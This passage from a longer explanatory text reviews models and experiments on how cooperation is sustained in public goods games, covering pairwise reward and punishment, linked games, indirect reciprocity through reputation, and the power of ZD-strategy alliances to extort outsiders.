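| 8 | 10 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 11.3 |

The stricter player makes ambiguity unprofitable, while the more lenient one rewards it. Among players who give everything, nobody can tell the two apart.

This weakness was enough to destroy cooperation in simulations of 40 groups of 24 members, who played in pairs within their group. Cooperative reciprocity could spread and last when the model excluded ambiguous strategies, but when it allowed them, cooperation often spread and never lasted. Escalating strategies drifted until ambiguous ones could invade, and de-escalating strategies then replaced the ambiguous ones. Extending the interaction from 100 rounds to 1,000 made little or no difference, and cooperation stayed very low even when each gift was worth four times what the giver gave up.

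Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation by itself either. In a model where groups sometimes fought and the richer group tended to win, one-shot cooperation evolved within groups only under a narrow combination of conditions: few members moved between groups, those who did moved before playing, so that the gains stayed in the group that produced them, and the richer group was very likely to win. Otherwise, groups became too similar or cooperative groups gained too little from their wealth.

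Repetition and group competition together sustained cooperation within groups under a much wider range of conditions, though not all. Repeated play produces groups that cooperate at a high level for a time, and competition favours these groups over those where cooperation has begun to decline. The differences between groups could be small, making up only about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies.

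The combined model also predicts how people should treat members of other groups. In the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, members of the Ngenika and Perepka groups played a single round of a similar game with five kina each, about half a good day's wage for a labourer. They initially gave more to members of their own group. In reply to a gift, they escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other. Only the model with both mechanisms reliably predicts this pattern. Still, a single round between two groups cannot show how the behaviour evolved, and people might play the same way because they had learned local norms about insiders and outsiders.

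### What a further mechanism must repair

Giving players more influence over one another would help in large groups, where one member's retaliation barely affects a defector. It would not stop drift, because as long as nobody defects, players who would punish a defector earn no more than those who would not. The same is true of contributors who would punish and contributors who leave punishment to others. To stop drift, a mechanism has to reward willingness to punish even when nobody is defecting, or keep enough variety in the population to expose players who lack that willingness.

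When the temptation to defect grows, the measures that protect cooperation must grow with it. In Stewart and Plotkin's game, a player who defects saves C, so a fine of 2 deters defection when C is 1 but not when C rises to 3. Similarly, in Akçay's model, a charge on links that protects cooperation at one level of benefit can be too small at a higher one.

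## How can repeated dealings between pairs hold up contributions to the whole group?

A member who stops contributing in response to a defector hurts the other contributors as much as the defector. But people who share a project usually also deal with each other in pairs, as when colleagues cover each other's shifts or neighbours lend each other tools. If these dealings follow each round of the group project, a member can keep contributing and refuse help only to those who did not contribute. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, call this a targeted interaction because it rewards or harms one chosen member instead of the whole group.

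### An illustration with eight players

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that after each round of contributions, every pair in the eight-player game meets and each player can help the other. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by 0.1 and raises the receiver's by 0.5, so two players who help each other each gain 0.4. Players help anyone who has contributed and has helped them before, and stop helping anyone who fails to contribute.

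A player who withholds his contribution saves 0.75. The other seven then refuse to help him and he stops helping them, so he loses 7 × 0.4 = 2.8. One round of this leaves him 2.05 worse off, so the others could resume helping him once he contributes again, and an accidental lapse would not have to end cooperation permanently.

This works only if the help is itself worth keeping up, because each pair is playing a small prisoner's dilemma. A member who contributes, accepts help from all seven partners and gives none saves 0.7 at once. If nobody helps him after that, he has no reason to contribute either, so in each later round he saves 0.75 and loses 2.8, a net loss of 2.05. If δ is the chance of another round, he can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds, and helping pays if

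0.7 < 2.05 × δ/(1 − δ).

This holds when δ is above about 0.25. The threat that everyone will stop contributing for good after one defection works only when δ is above 3/7, and carrying it out destroys the whole project.

Each member has to know what each partner put into the pool, since the total doesn't show who held back. He also has to recognise his partners from round to round and remember whether they helped him. He doesn't need to know what happens between other pairs, as he would if he based his help on reputation.

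### Reward and punishment between pairs

Rand and colleagues tested the idea with 192 students from the Boston area in anonymous groups of four. Each student stayed with the same three people for 50 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In each round, everyone received 20 units and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split them equally among the four, so a student who kept all 20 units ended the round with 12 more than if they had contributed them.

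In three of the four conditions, students then saw what each member had contributed and chose an action towards each of the others. A reward cost the giver 4 units and gave the receiver 12. A punishment also cost the punisher 4 units and took 12 from the person punished.

| Condition | Groups | Contributions from first round to last | Groups that reached full contribution | Highest possible payoff per round |
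|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 16 | Fell | 4 | 32 |
| Punishment | 10 | No significant change | 8 | 32 |
| Reward | 11 | Rose | 8 | 56 |
| Both | 11 | Rose | 9 | 56 |

Reward kept contributions up as well as punishment did. Groups in all three conditions with a second stage also came equally close to their highest possible payoff, and closer than the control groups did. With only ten or eleven groups per condition, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between reward and punishment.

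In absolute terms, even the lowest-earning group in the reward condition earned more than the highest-earning group in the punishment condition. Much of this advantage comes from the payoffs set in the experiment, since every reward created 8 units. Rand and colleagues treat this gain as central to their argument that, if several kinds of targeted interaction sustain contributions equally well, a group does best with one that also produces something. That is a good argument for linking a group project to chances for members to help each other, but it doesn't show that rewards motivate people better than fines.

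In the condition with both options, students used rewards more and punishments less as the game went on. Groups that were more likely to reward average or above-average contributors had higher contributions and payoffs, while groups that were more likely to punish low contributors did not contribute more and had slightly lower payoffs. The link between rewards and contributions remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for each group's first-round contributions. But it is based on ten groups that developed their own habits, so some other difference between the groups could explain it.

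Refusing a reward is also a kind of punishment. In the reward condition, two students who rewarded each other gained 8 each per round, so a free rider whom all three others stopped rewarding lost 24 after saving 12 by not contributing. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may punish each other mainly this way, because it is less aggressive than doing damage and may harm a continuing relationship less. It is also cheaper for the punisher than doing damage, which matters for whether punishers can survive in an evolving population.

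Earlier experiments had found rewards largely ineffective. Rand and colleagues attribute this to designs that changed the groups or reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that nobody could return a favour to the person who had done it. The size of the rewards may also have mattered. In Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2006), *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, the receiver of a reward got exactly what the giver paid. Two people who exchange such rewards end up where they started, so neither loses anything when the exchange stops. The same would be true in the eight-player illustration if help cost 0.5 and was worth 0.5.

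### Why linking games makes cooperation easier to find

A second game may not help sustain cooperation, because it gives players both another way to retaliate and another opportunity to defect. Economists who studied firms competing in several markets showed that if two players play two copies of the same dilemma, full cooperation is an equilibrium under exactly the same conditions as in one copy.

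In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) asked instead how often cooperation evolves. In their main model, two players interact repeatedly, playing two games in every round. In each game, a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 5 units in the first game or 3 in the second. Players respond to what the other did in the last round. In the unlinked version they treat the games separately, while in the linked version a defection in one game can affect how they play both.

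| | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| Linked | 87.2% | 64.4% |

The explanation is that more strategies can enforce cooperation when the games are linked. Donahue and colleagues call a strategy a partner if two players who use it cooperate in both games and neither could gain by switching strategies. Without linking, a partner must punish a defection within the same game, by enough to cancel the defector's gain. Someone who defects in the second game saves 1, so the other player must reduce the probability of cooperating there by at least 1/3, which makes the defector lose at least 3 × 1/3 = 1. With linking, only the total loss across both games matters. The other player could keep cooperating fully in the second game and cooperate in the first with probability 0.8, so that the defector loses 5 × 0.2 = 1.

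This flexibility matters even when the games are identical. Suppose two games each have a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Among strategies that always continue full cooperation but whose other responses are chosen at random, Donahue and colleagues' conditions imply that 44 percent are partners if the games are unlinked and 69 percent if they are linked. A population that tries strategies at random will therefore find a partner strategy more often when the games are linked, even though linking creates no new equilibrium outcome here.

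Linked partner strategies also last longer. In the simulations with benefits of 5 and 3, it took an average of about 1,000 random newcomers to displace an unlinked partner strategy and more than 18,000 to displace a linked one. The newcomer that replaced a linked partner was also more likely to be a partner itself. Linking does not stop neutral drift, but it makes drift less dangerous because more of the strategies that drift can lead to are also safe.

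When players could also take their own last move into account, they tended to adopt a rule that Donahue and colleagues call "cooperate if coordinated". A player using this rule cooperates in every game if, in each game last time, both players made the same choice, and otherwise defects in every game. Win-stay lose-shift, applied to each game separately, needs a benefit of at least twice the cost in every game. "Cooperate if coordinated" only needs the total benefit across games to be at least twice the total cost, so a game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1 can sustain cooperation in another with the same cost and a benefit of only 1.5.

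These results concern two players, so they do not directly show that pairwise help would evolve alongside a public goods game. They also depend on the kind of game. In some coordination games, where players can do well together without any threat of retaliation, linking slightly reduced cooperation.

### How many partners does a member need?

A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs in a group of eight, 741 in a group of 39 and 499,500 in a group of 1,000. Members of a large group cannot deal regularly with everyone else, and many will never meet. If the mechanism required every pair to interact repeatedly, it would fail in large groups, where ordinary retaliation is weakest.

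It does not need every pair, however. In the illustration, each partner who refuses help costs a defector 0.4 a round. With r fixed at 2, the gain from withholding a contribution rises with group size but never exceeds 1, so three partners are enough in a group of any size. Having fewer partners does require relationships to last longer. The table gives the lowest chance of another round at which helping and contributing both pay:

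| Partners per member | Group of 8 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too few | Too few |
| 2 | 0.80 | Too few |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016), in *Think global, act local*, found that dealings with a few partners can be enough to sustain contributions to the group among people as well. They recruited 646 participants for an online game in groups of 17 to 60, with an average of 39. In each of 20 rounds, everyone received 20 units to keep or contribute, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and shared them among the whole group. Each participant then played a prisoner's dilemma with the same two neighbours and could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18. Participants could see what their neighbours had contributed to the group in one condition but not in the control.

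Contributions held steady when participants could see them and fell from round to round in the control condition, where they could not. The average difference was 5.7 units. Neighbours cooperated about as much overall in both conditions. Compared with how much control participants cooperated with their neighbours, participants who could see contributions cooperated no more with high contributors and about 20 percentage points less with low contributors. They were therefore punishing low contributors by refusing to cooperate with them, as Rand and colleagues had suggested people might.

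When one neighbour refused to cooperate with a low contributor, the refusal had no detectable effect. When both neighbours refused, the low contributor gave about 2 units more in the next round. The payoffs could explain the difference. In a group of 39, withholding all 20 units from the group saves a player about 19. Losing mutual cooperation costs 12 with one neighbour and 24 with two, so the loss exceeds the saving only when both refuse.

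Hauser and colleagues then repeated the game in a group of 1,000, giving each person only one partner. This time people in the control condition also saw one contribution, but it came from a random member instead of their partner. Contributions again held steady when people could link the two games and declined when they could not, but the difference was smaller, about 1.5 units. By the same arithmetic, one partner should not have been enough to sustain contributions, because withholding everything saved almost 20 units and the partner could take away only 12. Hauser and colleagues suggest that participants wanted others to see them as cooperators. If so, part of the effect came from being observed by someone who mattered to them, and players who care only about payoffs might not show that part.

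A later experiment in Japan had a less encouraging result. In *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2020) had 16 people contribute to a common pool. In two conditions, the 16 were split into four local groups whose members could reward and punish only each other. Contributions held up when each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every one of the 16, but they were lower and fell over time when it returned only 0.1. At this lower return, contributions held up if all 16 could reward and punish one another.

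The difference is that a local group gains by defecting together only at the lower return. If its four members each withhold one unit, each saves 1. At the higher return, each also loses 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so they are worse off. At the lower return, each loses only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so they gain by free riding on the other twelve while continuing to reward each other. The participants seem to have responded to this. They still rewarded contributors more than non-contributors, but by less than in the other conditions, and Ozono and colleagues conclude that people used rewards to benefit their local group.

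By this reasoning, Hauser and colleagues' groups should have failed too. In their group of 1,000, a contribution of one unit returned a combined 0.004 units to the contributor and his partner. Their participants did not learn how much the whole group was contributing. This may have hidden how little their own contributions mattered, but neither experiment tested that possibility. Ozono and colleagues also had only 10 to 18 groups in each condition. The safest arrangement is probably one in which the people who help each other also gain jointly from each other's contributions.

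### When linked games fail together

Linking games can also spread a breakdown in cooperation if trouble in one game leads players to defect in another. In *Multigame contact and cooperation*, Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) had students in Lausanne play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either both with the same partner or each with a different one. Mutual cooperation earned 135 points in both games, but defecting against a cooperator earned 216 in the hard game and 144 in the easy one. With a one-half chance of another round, two players could in theory sustain cooperation in the hard game only if they could also threaten to end cooperation in the easy one.

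Sharing a partner did not raise cooperation on average, although students clearly linked the games. In a second experiment they played the hard game first and saw its outcome before playing the easy one, much as members in the illustration see contributions before they decide whom to help. Cooperation in the hard game was now higher among those who had the same partner in both. But the overall rate was not significantly different, because cooperation in the easy game no longer survived so often by itself:

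| Outcome in a round | Same partner | Different partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both games cooperative | 41% | 23% |
| Only one cooperative | 10% | 37% |
| Neither cooperative | 49% | 40% |

The published version, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024), *Multigame Contact*, calls this a double-edged sword.

Newer experiments have supported the theory less. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, built a model in which players learn by comparing their payoff with what another strategy would have earned them. Like Donahue and colleagues' model, it predicted more cooperation when the same two people play two games at once. Yet when 316 students in the UK played, they cooperated less than students who had only one game, whether they had the same partner in both games or different ones. Rossetti and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the earlier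 prediction. Two games are also harder to follow than one, and the researchers suggest, based on their model, that imperfect memory makes people more likely to let one game affect the other.

In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) paired a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates. Playing both with the same partner could reduce cooperation in the dilemma and coordination in the stag hunt. Many participants retaliated only in the game where their partner had defected, which was too mild to prevent defections. Others occasionally retaliated in both, which disrupted the game that had been going well.

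A person with seven relationships to manage may also be let down by one partner and retaliate against another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that such spillovers, or crosstalk, make reciprocity harder to sustain and require more forgiveness.

These failures are easier to reconcile with the success of Rand and colleagues' groups given what linking adds in each case. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can already retaliate against each other in that game, so a second game mainly raises the stakes. In a large public goods game, however, players cannot respond to a particular member without the pairwise stage. Hauser and colleagues' control condition supports this reading, because people there played the same pairwise game but could not link it to the group project, and contributions still declined.

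### Cooperation in the wrong things

Close relationships can also sustain cooperation that harms everybody outside them. A police officer who reports a partner for taking a bribe may find that the partner does not back him up in a dangerous situation. Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions across multiple games*, modelled teams that face a random sequence of "good" games, where cooperation benefits society, and "bad" games, where it does harm. Each kind of game g arrives with probability p<sub>g</sub>, and cooperation in it is worth c<sub>g</sub> to each member. A team can sustain cooperation in both if the larger of the two temptations to defect is no greater than

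δ/(1 − δ) × (p<sub>G</sub>c<sub>G</sub> + p<sub>B</sub>c<sub>B</sub>).

Opportunities for corruption therefore add to the value of staying on good terms, and help to sustain the useful cooperation too.

An organisation can weaken these ties by reshuffling its teams, which lowers the effective δ. Reshuffling at the right rate ends cooperation in bad games and preserves it in good ones, but only if three conditions hold. Members must be more tempted to defect in bad games than in good ones, the good games must be able to sustain cooperation by themselves, and the good games must be frequent or valuable enough compared with the bad ones. If any condition fails, reshuffling can only preserve cooperation in both kinds of game or end it in both.

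Splitting the tasks can sometimes avoid this choice. A police chief could keep the teams that answer dangerous calls together and constantly reshuffle those that make traffic stops, where officers have more opportunities to take bribes. But the good games must then support cooperation without the bad ones. In one of Bendor and colleagues' numerical examples, the temptation to defect in a good game is 1, but future cooperation is worth only 0.75 to each member of a team that meets only good games. The team must spend two thirds of its time on the task with bad games before that value reaches 1. This analysis assumes that teams reach the equilibrium that is best for their members, so it describes cooperation that close teams could sustain but might not learn.

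Payments can be more selective, depending on what they reward. A bonus for useful cooperation makes the relationship more valuable, so it supports cooperation in both the useful and the harmful game. A reward for reporting a corrupt colleague raises the temptation to defect only in the harmful game, and as long as the reward deters collusion, the organisation never has to pay it.

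## Can refusing help to free riders replace paying to punish them?

In a large group, two members may meet only once, so neither can repay the other for help or for a refusal. But each may know how the other has treated third parties. Biologists use the term "indirect reciprocity" for helping those who have helped others. It gives everyone a reason to protect their reputation. Phelps (2016) found in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* that indirect reciprocity persists alongside direct repayment between pairs in groups of intermediate size.

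If a member's reputation also depends on what he gives to the group project, the others can discipline a free rider by not helping him. Fines can also discipline free riders, but they cost the punisher money. Sigmund explains in *Punish or perish?* that someone who contributes but never fines anybody does as well as the punishers when nobody defects, and better when somebody does. Such second-order free riders can spread until too few punishers remain to deter defectors.

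### One contribution, then many chances to help

In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), Panchanathan and Boyd modelled groups of n players who first decide, once, whether to contribute to a collective project. Contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff by a net C and gives the other members a total benefit B. Helping periods follow. In each, one randomly chosen player needs help, and each of the others can give up c to provide him with a benefit b. After each period, another follows with probability w.

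Everyone starts in good standing. A player who does not contribute loses it for life. A contributor loses it if he fails to help a needy player in good standing, whether by choice or because of illness or an accident. He regains it the next time he helps. Refusing to help a player in bad standing does not hurt the refuser's own standing.

Panchanathan and Boyd compare three strategies. Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everybody. Shunners contribute and try to help only players in good standing. Both kinds of helper fail by mistake with probability e. Once Shunners are common, rare Defectors cannot invade if

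(n − 1)/n × (1 − e) × (b − c) × (1 − we)/(1 − w) > C.

The left side is a Shunner's expected gain from mutual aid, none of which a Defector receives. The factor 1/(1 − w) is the average number of periods, 1 − e allows for help that fails to arrive, and 1 − we allows for times when the Shunner has lost his own standing.

The eight-player game fits this model, with C = 0.75 and B = 1.75. Suppose that help costs 0.1 and is worth 0.5, as in the earlier illustration with pairs, that it fails 5 percent of the time, and that w is 0.9, which gives ten periods on average. The left side is then 3.18, far above 0.75. An average of 2.4 periods would be enough. The table shows what one player of each type would earn among Shunners, leaving out the 1.75 that everyone gets from the others' contributions:

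| Type | Net gain from mutual aid | Gain after paying to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Shunner | 3.18 | 2.43 |
| Cooperator | 3.14 | 2.39 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 |
| Contributes but never helps | 0.47 | −0.28 |

The condition hardly depends on group size, since (n − 1)/n is already 0.875 in a group of eight and cannot exceed 1. Refusing help therefore seems to avoid the dilution that weakens ordinary retaliation, but this assumes that a needy player benefits equally from every helper. In a group of 1,000, he would receive nearly 500 units, yet a sick farmer who can use the help of seven neighbours at harvest time could hardly use that of 999. In addition, at most ten of the 1,000 members would ever be in need over ten periods.

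### Why refusing help pays

The Cooperator in the table earns 0.04 less than the Shunner because he helps people who have temporarily lost their standing. A Shunner refuses them, keeps what he would have spent on helping, and doesn't lose his own standing. Mistakes therefore benefit those who punish by refusing help, but hurt those who punish with fines, because they have to pay to impose another fine after each mistake. When a Shunner refuses, the group loses the gain that the help would have created.

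Without mistakes, everybody would stay in good standing and Cooperators could spread by drift, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players. An advantage of 0.04 is also so slight that Cooperators might still become common by chance in a small population. Under the imitation rule described earlier, with β = 1, a player has a 51 percent chance of copying somebody who earns 0.04 more.

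Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model leaves out people who receive help without giving any. He shows with a simplified version that cooperation breaks down once they enter. The last row of the table suggests that the full rules would keep them out, because a contributor who never helps loses his standing the first time he refuses somebody who deserves help, and never regains it. Fowler's objection is more serious for a group that remembers who contributed but not who helped.

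### Experiments that alternate the two games

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck had already tried the combination on people in 2002. Semmann (2003) reports in *Human Cooperative Behavior* that 114 students in Hamburg played 20 rounds under pseudonyms in 19 groups of six. In a public goods round, each student could contribute 2.50 Deutschmarks, which the experimenters doubled and divided among all six. In a helping round, each could pay 2.50 to give another member 4, after seeing all of that member's past decisions in both games. No student could help someone who could help them in return.

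Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds, and their contributions stayed close to their high starting level. The other nine played eight public goods rounds before any helping rounds, and their contributions fell. In the alternating groups, students refused help more often to members who had just withheld a contribution. Withholding saved a student 1.67 marks, and being refused help cost him 4. Withholding therefore paid unless it raised his chance of being refused by at least 42 percentage points or made others more likely to refuse him for more than one round.

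All the groups finished with four more public goods rounds. In round 17, the experimenters told about half of them that no helping rounds would follow. Contributions dropped in those groups but not in the groups that could still expect more helping rounds, so the students were evidently not contributing out of habit.

A later experiment supports this reading. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes how Semmann and colleagues gave each student two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over into the helping rounds. Students in 20 groups of six contributed far more under the one that carried over. In another experiment, students reacted the same way to a withheld contribution whether it had hurt their own public goods group or a different one, so they were responding to reputation and not simply getting even for their own losses.

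### Do people stop paying for punishment?

If refusing help works and saves money, people should stop using fines once both are available. The economist Bettina Rockenbach and Milinski tested this in 2006 with students in Erfurt, 144 of them according to the magazine Reason. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes the design. Students played 20 rounds in groups of eight and chose before each round which kind of group to join. In one experiment, they could build a reputation in both groups but could pay to fine each other in only one. In the other experiment, they chose between a group with fines and a group with neither fines nor reputation building.

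At the start of both experiments, 70 percent of students avoided the group with fines. In the first experiment, more and more students then moved to the group that combined fines with reputation. They spent two thirds less on punishment there than students in the group with fines alone, and they contributed more than students in any other group. They rarely fined anyone, but the free riders they did fine paid larger penalties.

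Refusing help therefore replaced most fines, but not all. Perhaps a fine remains useful against someone who expects to gain little from other people's help. The experiment does not show that combining the two by itself produced the highest contributions, because students chose their own groups and the more cooperative students may have preferred the combination.

### What a group decides to reward

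Panchanathan and Boyd's condition does not include the benefit B. It requires only that members gain more from mutual aid than they lose by performing the required act. The group in the table could just as well enforce a ritual that lowered each member's payoff by 3 and benefited nobody. Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge that the mechanism can stabilise harmful norms as easily as useful ones.

People give credit for contributions that bring the group nothing. Semmann reports an experiment in which students in groups of seven could help each other and also donate to UNICEF. One member of each group secretly followed the experimenters' instructions. When that member always gave to UNICEF, the others refused to help him 30 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when he never gave. The extra help returned only a third of what he had donated, so reputation alone would not have made the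 donations worthwhile.

A group that already practises mutual aid may also fail to make that aid depend on contributing to a useful project. Panchanathan and Boyd add a fourth strategy, the Reciprocator, who helps people in good standing but neither contributes to the project nor cares who does. If a few Shunners enter a population of Reciprocators, they refuse to help the Reciprocators, who have not contributed. The Reciprocators see this as a failure to help people in good standing, and stop helping the Shunners. The longer mutual aid goes on, the more the Shunners lose. Among Defectors, by contrast, a long period of mutual aid makes it easier for Shunners to spread, provided they meet each other more often than they would by chance.

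The same obstacle protects an existing norm from reformers, such as villagers who want to give credit for preserving a forest instead of clearing it. Panchanathan and Boyd think chance or competition between groups could still bring about the change. If the project benefits the group and Shunners can resist Defectors, the share of Shunners needed to displace the Reciprocators is less than half the population.

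### When a refusal looks selfish

This works only if people can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. A simpler rule, called image scoring, adds a point for each act of help and subtracts one for each refusal, whoever the other person was. If the others judged a Shunner only by his last decision, then in the eight-player example he would gain 0.1 by refusing a free rider but lose about 0.37 in expected help in the next period. Punishing would again leave him worse off, and second-order free riders would regain their advantage.

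Milinski and colleagues tested which rule people use by adding a player, secretly instructed never to help, to each of 23 groups of six ordinary students. Students who refused to help this player were penalised by others almost as often as image scoring predicts, although under the standing rule nobody should think worse of them. The students seemed to expect the penalty, because they made up for these refusals by helping the rest of the group more often.

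Milinski argues that standing requires too much information. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know whether the person refused was in good standing, which depends on whether that person's own last refusal was justified, and so on. With image scoring, a person with a score of +15 remains a good prospect even if the observer has missed several of his decisions. But *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews models in which image scoring fails to stabilise cooperation when people sometimes fail to help by mistake. Milinski cites newer models that defend scoring, so theorists have not settled the matter. Either way, the claim that individuals lose nothing by refusing to help is weaker for people than for Shunners.

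### When people disagree about reputations

Panchanathan and Boyd also assume that everyone knows what everyone else did. They did not analyse errors of perception, because the mathematics became intractable. Suppose Ann contributes but Dan believes she did not. When Ann needs help, Dan refuses. The others know she contributed, so they think Dan's refusal was selfish and refuse to help him. Dan thinks he acted properly, so he thinks badly of them too. In this model the damage could last, because failing to contribute ruins a person's standing for life.

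Theorists have studied such disagreements mostly in games between pairs, using eight norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found can sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that these "leading eight" become less effective when people form their own opinions from unreliable information, because one disagreement affects how they judge later actions. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that more finely graded reputations can help, since a single misjudgment then need not change someone's reputation from good to bad. Failing to observe some actions may matter less. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, it mainly changed how fast opinions settled.

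Private opinions cause a further difficulty when the whole group is the recipient. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, simulated populations of 60 playing in groups of ten. Players using one of the eight norms judged whether enough of the other nine were good before deciding whether to contribute. Outsiders observed 90 percent of the games and misread 5 percent of the actions. When players required all nine others to be good, more than 70 percent of the players who never contributed had good reputations under four of the norms. Hardly any group met this standard, so withholding counted as justified, even when free riders did it. Cooperation was highest under a moderate standard.

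These results considerably weaken the case for refusing help where members judge each other from scattered observations. They matter less where everyone sees the same record, as Milinski's students did on a screen showing every decision. The experiments show that refusing help can work under good conditions, but they do not show that it still works when there is gossip and misunderstanding.

A shared record does not solve the problem when people disagree about what deserves credit. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, point out that earlier models put each person in only one cooperative group. In their model, people belong to a smaller and a larger group at once, and under a range of realistic conditions, reputation in the smaller group undermines reputation in the larger one. For example, an official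 who gives a public job to his cousin may lose the respect of strangers but keep the help of his family, which may be worth more to him.

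## How much more control does an alliance have than its members acting alone?

Refusing to help a free rider works only if the others know who he is and agree on what he deserves. Players who know only how many people contributed can still gain influence by acting together. In the paper that extended ZD strategies to groups, Hilbe and colleagues call players who coordinate an alliance and the rest of the group outsiders. In their first model of an alliance, the allies agree beforehand on a common ZD strategy and then decide separately in each round. In their second, the allies also coordinate every move, so that either all of them contribute or none does.

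### The slope of an alliance

A ZD player fixes how the average payoff of all the others follows his own. Suppose that k of the n players do this with the same slope s and baseline l. They then all earn the same amount, A, and the outsiders earn O on average. For any one ally, the others are k − 1 allies and n − k outsiders, so his relation becomes

[(k − 1)A + (n − k)O] / (n − 1) = sA + (1 − s)l.

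Solving for O gives a relation of the same form,

O = S × A + (1 − S) × l, with S = [(n − 1)s − (k − 1)] / (n − k).

Hilbe and colleagues call S the effective slope of the alliance. They prove that S must lie between −1/(n − k) and 1, and that the relation holds whatever the outsiders do, even if they form their own alliance. With eight players, four of them allies, and a slope of 0.8, S is (5.6 − 3)/4 = 0.65.

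The slope falls because all the allies earn the same payoff, so any gap between one ally's payoff and the average of the other players' payoffs must come entirely from the outsiders. An alliance multiplies the distance between the slope and 1 by (n − 1)/(n − k). Here that factor is 7/4, so the distance grows from 0.2 to 0.35.

A generous alliance bears more of any loss at a slope of 0.65 than at 0.8. If each ally earns 0.20 less than under full cooperation, the outsiders earn 0.13 less on average at the lower slope and 0.16 less at the higher one. In an extortionate alliance, the lower slope reduces the outsiders' earnings from 80 to 65 percent of what the allies earn. A fair alliance gains nothing from its size because its slope stays at 1. Its members earn the outsiders' average, although individual outsiders can earn very different amounts.

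The table shows how the effective slope changes with the number of allies in the eight-player game. The last column gives the most an extortionate alliance can earn, as a multiple of the outsiders' average, if its members choose their slope to maximize it.

| Allies | Effective slope if each uses 0.8 | Highest multiple through extortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 5 |
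| 4 | 0.65 | No limit |
| 5 | 0.53 | No limit |
| 6 | 0.30 | No limit |
| 7 | −0.40 | No limit |

With seven allies at 0.8, the effective slope S is negative, so the one outsider earns more when the allies earn less. This happened when a lone defector earned 1.20 against seven generous players who earned 0.51 each. S depends on how many players use the strategy, whether or not they agreed to use it. An agreement only ensures that enough of them do. To keep S positive, an alliance must become stricter as it grows, because its members need a slope above (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.43 for four allies and 0.86 for seven.

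Allies cannot gain power by dividing up roles. Hilbe and colleagues show that allies need the same slope to enforce a relation together, and that if their baselines differ, the alliance's baseline is the average. The results also hold approximately in games that end. After M rounds, a single ally's relation is off by at most 1/(φM), where φ sets how strongly the ally reacts. With φ = 1, the error is at most 0.01 after 100 rounds.

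### Extortion without limit

The limit on extortion disappears at four allies because the alliance and the four outsiders then depend entirely on each other for their earnings. In the eight-player game, each contribution costs 1 and returns 0.25 to every player, so each half of the group receives 1 in total. The contributor's half therefore breaks even as a whole, while the other half gains 1.

An extortionate alliance of four with an effective slope of 0.65 returns 65 contributions for every 100 that the outsiders make. With a slope of 0.1, it returns ten, and its members earn ten times as much as the outsiders. If the allies never contribute, the outsiders earn 0 on average whatever they do.

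Three allies cannot go this far, because the five outsiders can do without them. Each outsider's contribution returns 1.25 to the five together, so if all of them contribute they earn 0.25 each. The allies can earn at most 1.25 by withholding, which is five times as much. In general, Hilbe and colleagues find that extortion has no limit once

k/n ≥ (r − 1)/r.

At this point the outsiders can no longer gain by contributing among themselves. The same condition determines when an alliance can be arbitrarily generous and when it can hold the outsiders' average payoff anywhere between the payoffs for full defection and full cooperation.

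The condition requires an alliance to include a certain share of the group. With r = 2, that share is half, so an alliance needs 50 members in a group of 100 and 500 in a group of 1,000. Alliances can therefore make up for the influence that individuals lose in large groups, but only by growing in proportion to the group. If the common project is more productive, they need a larger share, such as three quarters with r = 4, because the outsiders can manage better alone.

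Even when allies can take an unlimited multiple of what outsiders earn, their own earnings are limited. If all four outsiders always contribute, the four allies earn 1 each however little they return, the same as under full cooperation. A larger alliance loses by extorting, because it has to withhold contributions that would have benefited mainly its own members. For example, if six allies take ten times as much as two outsiders who always contribute, the allies earn 0.69 each and the outsiders 0.07. Allies can gain more from extortion when r is lower. With r = 1.5, three allies can keep the earnings of five outsiders who always contribute close to 0 and earn about 0.89 each, compared with 0.5 under full cooperation.

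### Allies who move together

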